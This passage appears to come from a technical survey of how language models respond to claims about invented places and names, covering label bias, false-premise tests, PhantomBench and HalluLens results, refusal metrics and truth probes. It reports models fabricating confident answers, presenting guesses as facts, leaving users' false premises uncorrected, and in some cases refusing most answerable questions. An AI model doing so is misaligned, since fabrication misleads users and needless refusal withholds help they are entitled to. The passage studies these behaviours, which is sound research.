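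An even split between "true" and "false" wouldn't prove inference either. The default Llama 3.2 3B came fairly close to one on invented cities, with 43% "true" and 57% "false", but it also called 71% of true statements about real cities false. Its answers about invented cities are probably little better than guesses.

A model that treats claims about nonexistent places as false is harder to distinguish from one that tends to answer "false". On one of Russell's two readings, "Staakess is not in Congo" is also false, so the first model would answer "false" to both that sentence and "Staakess is in Congo". A tester could add the pair "There is a city called Staakess" and "There is no city called Staakess". A model that treats the city as nonexistent should reject the first and accept the second, while one that always answers "false" would reject both.

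The Qwen 2.5 14B chat model's errors about real words, which nonexistence can't explain, suggest that it leans towards "false" when it is unsure. This probably contributes to its verdicts on invented cities too. On Word Definitions, it called 32% of true statements false but only 6% of false statements true. Assuming that two words are unrelated whenever it is unsure would not produce this gap. The model would wrongly reject some statements that two words are synonyms, but it would also wrongly accept some statements that two words are not synonyms. The dataset has about as many of one kind as of the other, so the two error rates should be similar.

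A model might also answer "false" to both versions because it infers that the city is elsewhere but overlooks the word "not". This seems unlikely for the Qwen model, at least with cities, because it judged more than 90% of the statements about real cities correctly, and half of those statements contained "not".

The model might infer that the claim is false because it estimates that most countries would be wrong, or because it follows a closed-world assumption, under which anything not on record is false. Passengers read a train timetable this way, assuming that a train missing from it doesn't run. A tester can tell the two apart by asking about a claim with only two possible answers, such as that Staakess has an even number of inhabitants. Only the closed-world assumption would then give the model a reason to answer "false".

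### Label bias in other true-or-false tests

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for the same tendency. It used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). In English, the models leaned towards answering "no", the opposite of the human tendency.

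*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no", and that this bias persists in current models, including ones trained to reason before answering. A tester therefore can't use the bias measured in one model to correct the results of another.

The form of the negation also matters. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* points out that the meaning of "yes" is often unclear in reply to a question like "Don't you agree?" If a tester asks "Isn't Staakess in Congo?", "yes" might confirm either the location or the doubt about it. A negated statement with the answers "correct" and "incorrect" avoids this ambiguity.

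One remedy is calibration. The tester first gives the model a statement with no real content, perhaps with a placeholder instead of a city, and records how it divides its probability among the labels. The tester then divides each later probability by the corresponding one for the placeholder and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example:

| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
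| Placeholder | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Claim about Staakess | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| After rescaling | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Calibration changes the verdict from "false" to "neither". But a claim about an invented city is almost a placeholder, so calibration removes most of the model's original answer, and the verdict then depends on small differences. Reporting the results both before and after calibration is safer.

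### Wording, order and the option to decline

Some models also did noticeably worse after small changes to the six-option prompt. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried one version that used "true" and "false" instead of "correct" and "incorrect", and another that shuffled the numbers attached to the answers. Shuffling appeared to hurt the chat models on City Locations, and the Qwen models seemed especially sensitive to phrasing.

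Shuffling can also help explain the excess of "false". The excess should move to whichever answer is now numbered 2 if the model is biased towards that number, and stay with "incorrect" if it is biased towards that judgment. Testers should try several orders, because a single shuffle might give "incorrect" another number that the model is also biased towards.

Without answers 3 and 4, a model cannot express the label "neither". The abstaining model in the example with 200 statements would have to choose "true" or "false", and its answers might then look like those of either of the other two models. Asking for a confidence level would help only if the model's stated confidence fell when it lacked information. Even when the option is included, a model may not use it, and Bio-Medical-Llama almost never did.

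A true-or-false test can also make a model look better informed than it is. In *I Tried to Trick 7 AI Models With Fake Facts*, ademolabalogun (2026) asked seven models to judge 20 fake historical facts and 20 real ones, and no model accepted any of the fakes. The test was one person's informal work, but the result is plausible. A model that answers "false" to every unfamiliar claim would get the same perfect score on the fakes. To tell whether a model is doing this, the tester would need to include true facts that are just as obscure.

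### Ranking countries by probability

A tester can also give the model the words "The city of Staakess is in" and compare the probabilities it assigns to different countries as the next words, without asking for a verdict. The probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so this produces a ranking even when the model has no information about the city.

Suppose the model gives France 4% and Congo 0.2%. France may rank higher only because its name is more common. The tester can check this by replacing Staakess with a hundred other invented names. If the averages are again 4% and 0.2%, the model's preference for France doesn't depend on the name Staakess.

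Suppose that for a real village the probability of Congo rises to 2%, ten times its average, while France stays at 4% and still ranks first. The increase, which the ranking doesn't show, suggests that the model has some information about the village, or is at least responding to the spelling of its name.

Country names also differ in length. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, Llama 3 and Mistral models split "Albania" into three tokens, whereas Gemma models have a single token for it. The probability of a longer name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

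$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{text}) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(u_l \mid \text{text}, u_1, \ldots, u_{l-1})$$

Here $u_l$ is the $l$-th of the name's $L$ tokens. A tester who compares only the first tokens may confuse countries whose names start with the same token, as Niger and Nigeria do in some models. Congo is also difficult to test because the model spreads probability over "Congo", "the Republic of the Congo", "the DRC" and other forms, which refer to two different countries.

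### When the claim is part of another request

People are more likely to ask a model for a travel plan for Staakess, or how far it is from the capital of Congo, than to ask whether a claim about the place is true. In response, the model can accept the claim, correct it, question it or decline to answer.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as a request for some property of a nonexistent entity. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them and abstained on the rest. The reported differences imply rates of made-up answers of about 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral, the three comparison models. The on-device model was not generally cautious, since it refused only 0.7% of 150 questions that did have answers. Its confidence was little help in identifying wrong answers,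 because on a separate set of factual questions it was close to 100% almost regardless of accuracy.

Models differ so much in how often they accept false premises that it is hard to give one figure. These differences also show that a small model can often notice a false premise.

A model may also have learned the relevant fact and still leave an error uncorrected. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) puts false claims into ordinary tasks, such as a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019 (the release was in 2023). It concludes that routine task requests suppress factual correction. So a model that accepts "Bissau is in Congo" while writing a travel plan may still have learned where the city is. Asking the model separately whether the claim is true would help to show whether it had.

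Longer replies are also harder to score. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge, which scores a reply 1 if it challenges the false premise, explicitly or implicitly, and 0 if it goes along with it. This works for errors about well-known subjects, but a model might reply to the Bissau claim with "No, Bissau is in Ghana". The judge might well give that reply a 1 for rejecting the false premise, although the model has only replaced one wrong country with another. A model with no information would do better to reply "I don't know a city called Bissau; could you check the name?", but that reply fits neither score well.

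Readers can find such replies unclear too. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) concludes that models respond ambiguously and ineffectively to users' factual errors. In part of the study, a user preparing for an exam wanted search terms. A model can fulfil such a request without saying whether the user's statement is right.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to obscure real places and people. A model needs information it may not have to correct a claim about an obscure village, but it only needs to detect that the information is missing to question the claim. A fair test would therefore score acceptance, correction, questioning and abstention separately, and check whether each correction is right. It would also include true claims about equally obscure places, because otherwise a model that challenges every unfamiliar claim would get a perfect score.

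## Comparing answers about unseen, rare and well-known entities

A model that declines to answer a question about where Staakess is may have detected that it lacks information about the city, or it may decline most questions about small places. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by asking the same questions about invented, rare and well-known entities and comparing the answers.

The less often an entity occurs in a model's training text, the more likely the model is to make things up about it. Jung and Gonen call this well established. They cite, among others, Kandpal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, and Mallen and colleagues (2023), who used Wikipedia page views to find obscure entities for their PopQA questions.

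In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers from refusals, which a plain accuracy score would treat alike. They sorted Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the encyclopedia's network of links, a rough guide to how often its content appears in training text. They generated 5,000 short-answer questions from 500 pages per group and put them to 13 models from 2024. On the most obscure pages, the Llama and Claude models declined to answer more often. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave a larger share of wrong answers there.

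Nearly all developers train on Wikipedia, so questions drawn from it can't test how a model responds to a name that never occurred in training. Researchers can test this with invented names instead.

### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented names. Of these, 36,901 are "terms", technical expressions modelled on real ones such as "nuclear chemistry". The other 25,510 are names of particular things, mostly events such as festivals, elections and accidents. (The paper's text gives 25,890 for this group, but the categories in its table add up to 25,510, and only that number fits the total.)

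The generator behind "Staakess" builds names from groups of a few letters, whereas PhantomBench mostly recombines whole words. To make a term, its program takes a real one and replaces half of its words with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". To make an entity, the program joins a word sequence that is common in some category, such as "Battle for", to a rarer one, such as "Wagner". Jung and Gonen then discarded every name with a match in the Dolma corpus.

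Each name goes into questions of four kinds:

- existence, such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?"
- meaning, such as "What does 'X' refer to?"
- date, such as "When did the event 'X' take place?"
- place, such as "In which country was the event 'X' held?"

The models readily answer questions about invented things. Researchers call fluent but unfounded statements hallucinations. Since there are no facts about an invented thing, Jung and Gonen count every response that doesn't abstain as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of such responses. A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, questions the name, asks for context or answers about a similar name that the user might have meant.

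Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge whether each response abstained. To validate its judgements, they had four people judge 120 responses. They then left out each person in turn and checked whether the model agreed with the other three about as well as that person did, with some allowance in the model's favour. The model met this standard for all four people. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so some of the responses it judged were its own.

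The table shows hallucination rates for eight of the models on a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities.

| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Terms: place | Entities: existence | Entities: meaning | Entities: date | Entities: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
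| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 19% | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 32% | 44% | 17% | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

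Six models answered questions about the full collection and hallucinated on an average of 16.2% of existence questions and 33.4% of meaning questions. Without Gemma 3 12B, the averages fall to 10.2% and 22.8%.

### Questions that take the entity for granted

In 33.3% of cases, Gemma 3 12B affirmed that an invented term existed, but it gave a meaning for the term in 87.3%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 2.8% and 35.0%. GPT-OSS 20B accepted only 4.7% of invented entities as real when asked whether they existed, but gave a location for 80.4%.

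Jung and Gonen explain this by presupposition, as in Strawson's reading of the sentence about the king of France. A user who asks when the Battle for Wagner took place assumes that it did, and the model accepts the assumption. The same would apply to a user who asks which country Staakess is in. A user who asks whether something exists raises the doubt openly.

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, though. Date questions, like meaning questions, presuppose that the thing exists, but Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on only 0.9% of date questions about terms, compared with 14.3% of existence questions. Three other models also did slightly better on dates than on existence. For invented entities, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly on existence (29.3%) and meaning (28.6%).

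Jung and Gonen suggest that the range of plausible answers also matters. A question about a date needs a specific answer, while many different descriptions could pass as a term's meaning. They also asked about the origin, uses and relatives of invented terms. These questions similarly allow many plausible answers, and they had higher hallucination rates than questions about dates and places.

Readers can work out what some of the invented terms would mean. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, combines the name of a real drug with the word for inflammation of the skin. Jung and Gonen count an inferred meaning as an abstention if the model presents it as a guess, but as a hallucination if the model presents it as a definition. The high hallucination rates for the meaning of terms therefore probably include some reasonable inferences that the model should have labelled as guesses.

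An entity's name can hint at its location in the same way, as with the invented Melbourne film festival. All ten models in this part of the study hallucinated more often about an entity's place than about its date. But eight of the ten showed the same difference for terms, which rarely contain place names, so the hints explain at most part of it.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models are not reliably better at noticing an invented name, even though they retain more about real ones. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on questions about the place of an invented entity falls from 33% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rises to 43% at 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it rises from 4% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion. In Bang and colleagues' test with other invented names, Llama 3.1's rate rose from 13% to 24% between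 the same two sizes but was only 7% at 405 billion.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did badly on everything in PhantomBench except existence questions. But Jung and Gonen didn't compare DeepSeek-R1 32B or GPT-OSS with a version of the same model without reasoning training, so other differences between the models could explain the poor results.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, from 20 datasets. Few of these concern unseen entities. A more typical question is how much medicine to give a dog, with the dose per kilogram provided but not the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained on such questions 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The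 same may well happen with unfamiliar names, but AbstentionBench doesn't test that case separately.

More reasoning doesn't always lead to more hallucination. Jung and Gonen report that GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. But their figures cover only finished responses, and at medium effort the model often hit the length limit. It finished 80% of its responses about the meaning of terms. Even if every unfinished one had been a hallucination, the rate would be about 53%, just below the 55% at low effort. It finished only 25% of its responses about the place of terms, so the true rate could be anywhere between 11% and 86%. That range is too wide to show whether the model hallucinated less than the 73% at low effort.

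Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral model (76% vs. 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (90% vs. 64%).

A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that the responses are free of errors either. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that had abstained. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about something related, and in 11, or 17.2% of the 64, at least one of those claims was false or referred to something that doesn't exist. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%. A user who asks about Staakess and hears that no such city is known, "but there is a town called Staaken in Poland", has still received false information.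 (Staaken is in Berlin.)

### Invented names as stand-ins for rare ones

Jung and Gonen also tested how well behaviour on invented names predicts behaviour on real ones. They sampled about 2,000 common names, with at least 500 matches in Dolma, and about 2,200 rare ones, with at most 15. They asked eight models the same four kinds of question about all of them. For each of the 64 combinations of model, kind of question and kind of name (term or entity), they computed the abstention rate on invented, rare and common names.

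The rates for invented names correlated more strongly with those for rare names (0.755) than with those for common names (0.322). The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, for instance by admitting uncertainty or suggesting a typo. With common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed but declined to give the requested detail, perhaps because a concept such as "nuclear chemistry" has no obvious place of discovery.

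This supports using invented names to compare models. If one model abstains much more than another on invented names, it will probably also abstain more on rare ones.

The correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal, however. Suppose a model abstains on 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of invented names for the four kinds of question, and on 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of rare names. The correlation is 1, but using the rates for invented names to estimate those for rare names would overestimate each one by 40 percentage points.

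These correlations also need careful interpretation because the 64 combinations come from only eight models and so aren't independent. A model that is cautious about everything unfamiliar contributes eight pairs of high values. The correlation for common names may be weaker partly because many models rarely abstained on them, and a quantity that barely varies tends to correlate weakly with anything else.

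The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy, since it covers how often models abstained, not how many of their answers about rare names were right. A date for a rare festival may be correct, while any date for an invented one is wrong. The correlation therefore can't show that a model with a high hallucination rate on invented names also gives many false answers about rare ones.

The invented names are somewhat less specific than the rare real ones. In a small sample rated by two people, invented entities scored 2.64 out of 5 for specificity and rare real ones scored 3.62. A model might ask for context about "Methods in Intelligent Human", one of the invented conferences, just because the name is vague. Also, a name that is rare in Dolma, the corpus Jung and Gonen searched, isn't necessarily rare in every model's training text. Only OLMo-7B, which they included for this reason, was trained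 on Dolma.

The comparison doesn't include real entities with no matches. Models probably treat an unseen village much as they treat an invented city or a village mentioned three times, but these data don't test that.

### A different set of invented names

Bang and colleagues tested language models on invented names in two tasks. For one, they swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For the other, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse, and kept 1,950 names for which a web search found nothing. They then asked models to describe each one and measured how often the response treated it as real.

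All 13 models accepted the swapped names more often than the names that language models had made up. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the swapped names and 19% of the others. One possible reason is that a scientific name carries information. When asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model said it was native to Mexico, which is a sensible guess because real plants with the same second name, such as the cactus *Echinocereus brandegeei*, grow there.

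The full PhantomBench test also includes four of the models. Its questions about meaning most closely match Bang and colleagues' requests for a description.

| Model | HalluLens, both tasks | PhantomBench, meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 51% |

Mistral 7B comes last in both tests, but Qwen 2.5 7B does well in one and poorly in the other. The tests use different names and different rules for judging responses. Bang and colleagues' judge checks whether the response shows a belief that the thing exists, so a cautious answer like the one about the plant can count against the model. Under Jung and Gonen's rules, a response passes if it expresses enough uncertainty. A figure such as "Qwen makes things up 49% of the time" therefore means little without the names, the question and the judge's instructions.

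Bang and colleagues also varied how often the city or country in an invented name occurs in books. This could show whether a model accepts an invented city more readily in France than in Malawi. They report that models accepted the fewest names for places of middling frequency, but then explain why models hallucinate more for such places, so the direction of the result is unclear.

### Why the test needs known entities

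A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has a hallucination rate of zero. To rule this out, a tester has to ask about known entities as well. Suppose two models each face 100 invented and 100 well-known names:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on invented names | 80 | 80 |
| Abstains on well-known names | 5 | 75 |
| Share of its abstentions that concern invented names | 94% | 52% |

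The two models would score the same on a test with only invented names. But when model A abstains, the name is probably invented (80 of 85 cases), while model B's abstentions are almost no help in telling whether a name is invented.

In Bang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku accepted similar shares of invented names as real, but responded very differently to questions drawn from Wikipedia.

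| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted invented names | 42% | 40% |
| Declined questions from Wikipedia | 4% | 64% |
| Answered correctly, of all Wikipedia questions | 53% | 18% |
| Answered wrongly, of those attempted | 45% | 51% |

Jung and Gonen found a milder version of this. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained the most on invented names, but they also tended to abstain more than the other models on common ones, so their results on invented names may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain. Most of the models still abstained much more on invented names than on common ones.

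The same point applies to tests that use only real entities. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of the questions in this benchmark, and GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half. But GPT-OSS 20B gave a location for 80% of PhantomBench's invented entities. The two studies differ in their questions and perhaps in their settings, but anyone judging the model by only one of them would call it overcautious based on KGHaluBench or reckless based on PhantomBench.

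### Measuring refusals against what a model knows

Whether Claude 3 Haiku's 64% reflects excessive caution depends on which questions it declined. Some questions are hard, such as Bang and colleagues' example asking who played the flute on the song "Living in the Material World". Haiku was right to decline if it would have got most of the declined questions wrong.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, designed a measure for this, the Refusal Index. For each question $i$, let $r_i$ be the probability that the model refuses and $w_i$ the probability that it gets the question wrong. The index is the correlation between the ranks of the two:

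$$\mathrm{RI} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(r_i), \mathrm{rank}(w_i)\big)$$

It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

Nobody can read these probabilities off a single response, so Pan and colleagues question the model twice. On the first pass, it may refuse. On the second, it has to answer the questions it refused. The tester then sorts all questions into four groups. Suppose two models each refuse 30 of 100 questions, and each would get 50 wrong if it had to answer all of them:

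| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, wrong on the second pass | 27 | 15 |
| Refused, right on the second pass | 3 | 15 |
| Answered wrongly | 23 | 35 |
| Answered correctly | 47 | 35 |
| Refusal Index | about 0.78 | 0 |

Model D was no better than chance at choosing which questions to refuse, since it was wrong on half of the questions it answered and would have been wrong on half of those it refused.

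Pan and colleagues calculate the index from the four counts by assuming that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse and one for its tendency to be wrong. They assume that both scores can be rescaled to follow a normal distribution, and that the model refuses or errs when the corresponding score passes a threshold. The totals (here 30 refusals and 50 errors) determine the thresholds. The method then finds the correlation $\rho$ between the scores that best reproduces the four counts and converts it to a rank correlation with $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$. For model C, $\rho$ is about 0.79.

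Five models scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on Wikipedia questions of the kind Bang and colleagues used, so their refusals were much better than random but still far from ideal. Telling a model to be more cautious changed how often it refused but had little effect on the index. The index is therefore more informative than the refusal rate for comparing models, since a developer can change the rate with one sentence in the instructions. Across 16 models, accuracy was a weak predictor of the index. The developer was a stronger one, with the Claude models scoring highest.

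The index doesn't work on invented names alone, because every answer about them is wrong and there are no differences in error to compare with refusals. A tester could mix invented and real entities, as Pan and colleagues did when they combined unanswerable questions with an equal number from Wikipedia. The ratio would have to be fixed, because the score would partly depend on it. The second pass also rests on the assumption that a forced answer reveals what the model knew, but a model that is no longer allowed to refuse may guess carelessly.

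### Models of 2026 and the effect of web search

The newest models in Jung and Gonen's test date from 2025. For the leading models of 2026, developers and independent testers have mostly published results on hard questions about real things. These results show how a model balances answering against abstaining, but they cover rare and well-known entities rather than unseen ones.

Anthropic compared its models Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer without search or documents. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

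*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Mythos Preview, describes a test with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. These are about the closest to unseen facts that these tests include. Anthropic asked about them in 12 languages. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly, said it was unsure about 55.2%, and answered the remaining third or so correctly.

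AA-Omniscience, an independent test of recall without web search, penalises wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%. On that reading, even one of the best models usually guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly.

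MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate on the same test, at 1%. Such a small model can't know most of the answers, so it presumably declines nearly every question, even more than model B in the example.

Jung and Gonen noticed that the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which can search the web before they answer, often abstained on invented names, probably because the search found nothing. They published no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. They also expect search to help less in languages with less material online and with rare names, where a few poor matches may prompt a made-up answer. Some organisations, for instance in health care or national security, may be unable to allow searches.

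Search also makes invented names a worse substitute for real unseen ones. The model can find an unseen village on a map and answer correctly, while a search for Staakess finds nothing, or perhaps the published dataset that places it in Marbate. Testers should therefore switch search off to learn what a model does without internal knowledge, but leave it on and include real villages alongside the invented cities to learn what users will experience.

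## Reading the model's verdict from its internal activations

A model's answers depend on how the question is worded and on biases such as favoring the answer "false". Researchers try to avoid both effects by examining the model's activations as it processes a statement, without requiring it to answer. They train a small classifier, called a truth probe, on the activations for labeled statements and then apply it to the activations for new ones.

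### A probe made from two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced one of the simplest truth probes. They gave Meta's LLaMA-13B short statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" and recorded the activations at the final full stop, in layer 13. These form a list of several thousand numbers. Marks and Tegmark averaged the lists for true statements ($\mu^+$) and for false ones ($\mu^-$), and subtracted one average from the other:

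$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The result $\theta$ points from the average activations of the false statements to the average activations of the true ones. To score a new statement, the probe multiplies each of the statement's activations by the matching number in $\theta$ and adds up the products. If the point halfway between the two averages scores zero, a positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. A refined version also corrects for how the activations vary within each group.

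Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes only on numerical comparisons ("x is larger than y"), and these probes were at least 92% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Other probes they trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did poorly on most of the true-or-false statements, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausible wording.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had criticised earlier probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Marks and Tegmark report that they found a probe by Azaria and Mitchell failed on statements containing "not". This suggests that the probe had detected something that only correlates with truth in the training statements. It might, for example, have measured how strongly the model associates a city with a country. That association is as strong in "Riga is not in Latvia" as in "Riga is in Latvia", so the probe would label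 both statements true.

Marks and Tegmark found a similar problem. In LLaMA-13B, the direction for city statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other subjects, probably because a feature that correlates with truth in one half of the data has the reverse correlation in the other half, so it no longer predicts the label.

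### Why a two-way probe has to choose

Suppose a model had only two activations, and they averaged (2, 3) for true statements about familiar cities and (−2, 3) for false ones. The difference between the averages is (4, 0), and their midpoint is (0, 3), so the score is four times the first activation and doesn't depend on the second.

| Statement | Activations | Score | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
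| Riga is in Latvia | (1.5, 4) | 6 | 0.998 |
| Riga is in Estonia | (−1, 2) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Staakess is in Congo | (0.5, −3) | 2 | 0.88 |

The statement about Staakess is far from both averages because its second activation is −3 rather than near 3. The probe doesn't use that activation, since it doesn't help separate true statements from false ones. It outputs 0.88 for the statement, which looks like a fairly confident "true". The probe favours one label unless the score is exactly zero, which almost never happens.

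A tester could count scores near zero as "neither", but would have to decide how near. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that an output of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model might lack the information or the probe might be bad at reading it. They cite Herrmann and Levinstein's argument that a truth probe should provide usable estimates of uncertainty as well as labels. Rescaling a score to between 0 and 1 doesn't make it such an estimate.

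### Setting the boundary with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to decide which scores are too unusual for a label. It needs a calibration set of labelled statements that played no part in training the probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad first measured how badly each statement's score $z$ fits its label, with $y = 1$ for "true" and $y = -1$ for "false":

$$s = e^{-yz}$$

This misfit is small when the score clearly agrees with the label and large when it contradicts it. For a new statement, the method tries out each label in turn and compares the misfit with those in the calibration set. With $n$ calibration statements, of which $k$ have a misfit at least as large, the label gets the value

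$$\psi = \frac{1+k}{1+n}$$

The method keeps the label if this value is above 0.1.

Suppose the calibration set has five true statements, with scores of 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and four false ones, with scores of −3.5, −3, −2 and −1. Three new statements would come out like this:

| New score | Value for "true" | Value for "false" | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | true |
| −1.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | false |
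| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

Four calibration statements fit their labels worse than the score of 2.2 fits "true", so its value is 5/10. A score of 0.4 fits both labels worse than any calibration statement fits its own, so the method rejects both labels. In this example, it does the same for every score between −1 and 1. If the probe had made mistakes on the calibration set, the method might instead keep both labels for a score near zero. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad labelled a statement "neither" unless exactly one label remained.

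They expected this to leave invented cities unlabelled. If a probe measures support for a claim, a statement with no support either way should score somewhere in the middle. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to expect this. It proposes that truth directions build on facts the model has memorised, and that they develop because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in ordinary text. A model has no memorised facts about Staakess, so on this theory nothing would push the score in either direction.

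On the default version of Llama 3 8B, however, the mean-difference probe confidently labeled most statements about invented cities "true" or "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the probe relies on features that merely correlate with truth. In another of their examples, it correctly rated a false claim as false at the full stop but switched to "true" (0.95) at the question mark that ended the text.

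Conformal prediction couldn't have prevented this, because it uses only the score, which in the two-activation example leaves out the −3 that sets Staakess apart. The formula also treats an extreme score as an especially good fit, so an unusual statement can get a label if its score is extreme in either direction. The method is guaranteed to keep the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, but only for new statements of the same kind as the calibration set. For the mean-difference probe, that set contained only true and false statements, so the guarantee didn't apply to statements about invented cities.

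### A probe with three labels

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a probe, sAwMIL (short for "Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning"), that has "neither" as a separate label. It also reads every token of a statement instead of just the last one. They treat the tokens as a bag with a single label, without assuming that every token carries information about that label.

Training starts with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups by the boundary with the widest gap between them. In the classifier for "true", every token of a statement that isn't true should score −1 or lower. At least one token of a true statement should score about +1, but which one is unknown, so the requirement applies to the average score of the statement's tokens. If a true statement has ten tokens, with one at +1 and nine at −1, their average is −0.8, so the average has to reach about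 −0.8. Training penalizes violations of these requirements but doesn't rule them out.

Next, the trained classifier scores every token in the true statements. The method selects the top-scoring tokens that are also in the part of the statement that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" and what follows can qualify, since the claim is incomplete before that point. All unselected tokens count as negative examples. A second SVM then learns to separate the two groups, this time without regard to which statement each token came from.

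Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat the procedure to get three classifiers, which separate true, false and neither statements from everything else. Softmax regression, which rescales the three scores and turns them into probabilities, combines their results:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, rescaled scores of 1 for "true", 0 for "false" and 3 for "neither" give probabilities of 11%, 4% and 84%. Conformal prediction then selects which labels to keep, using a calibration set that includes all three kinds of statement. The probe abstains unless exactly one label remains. Abstaining is therefore no longer the same as "neither", a label the probe can assign with confidence when a statement is neither true nor false for the model.

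### Results over 16 models

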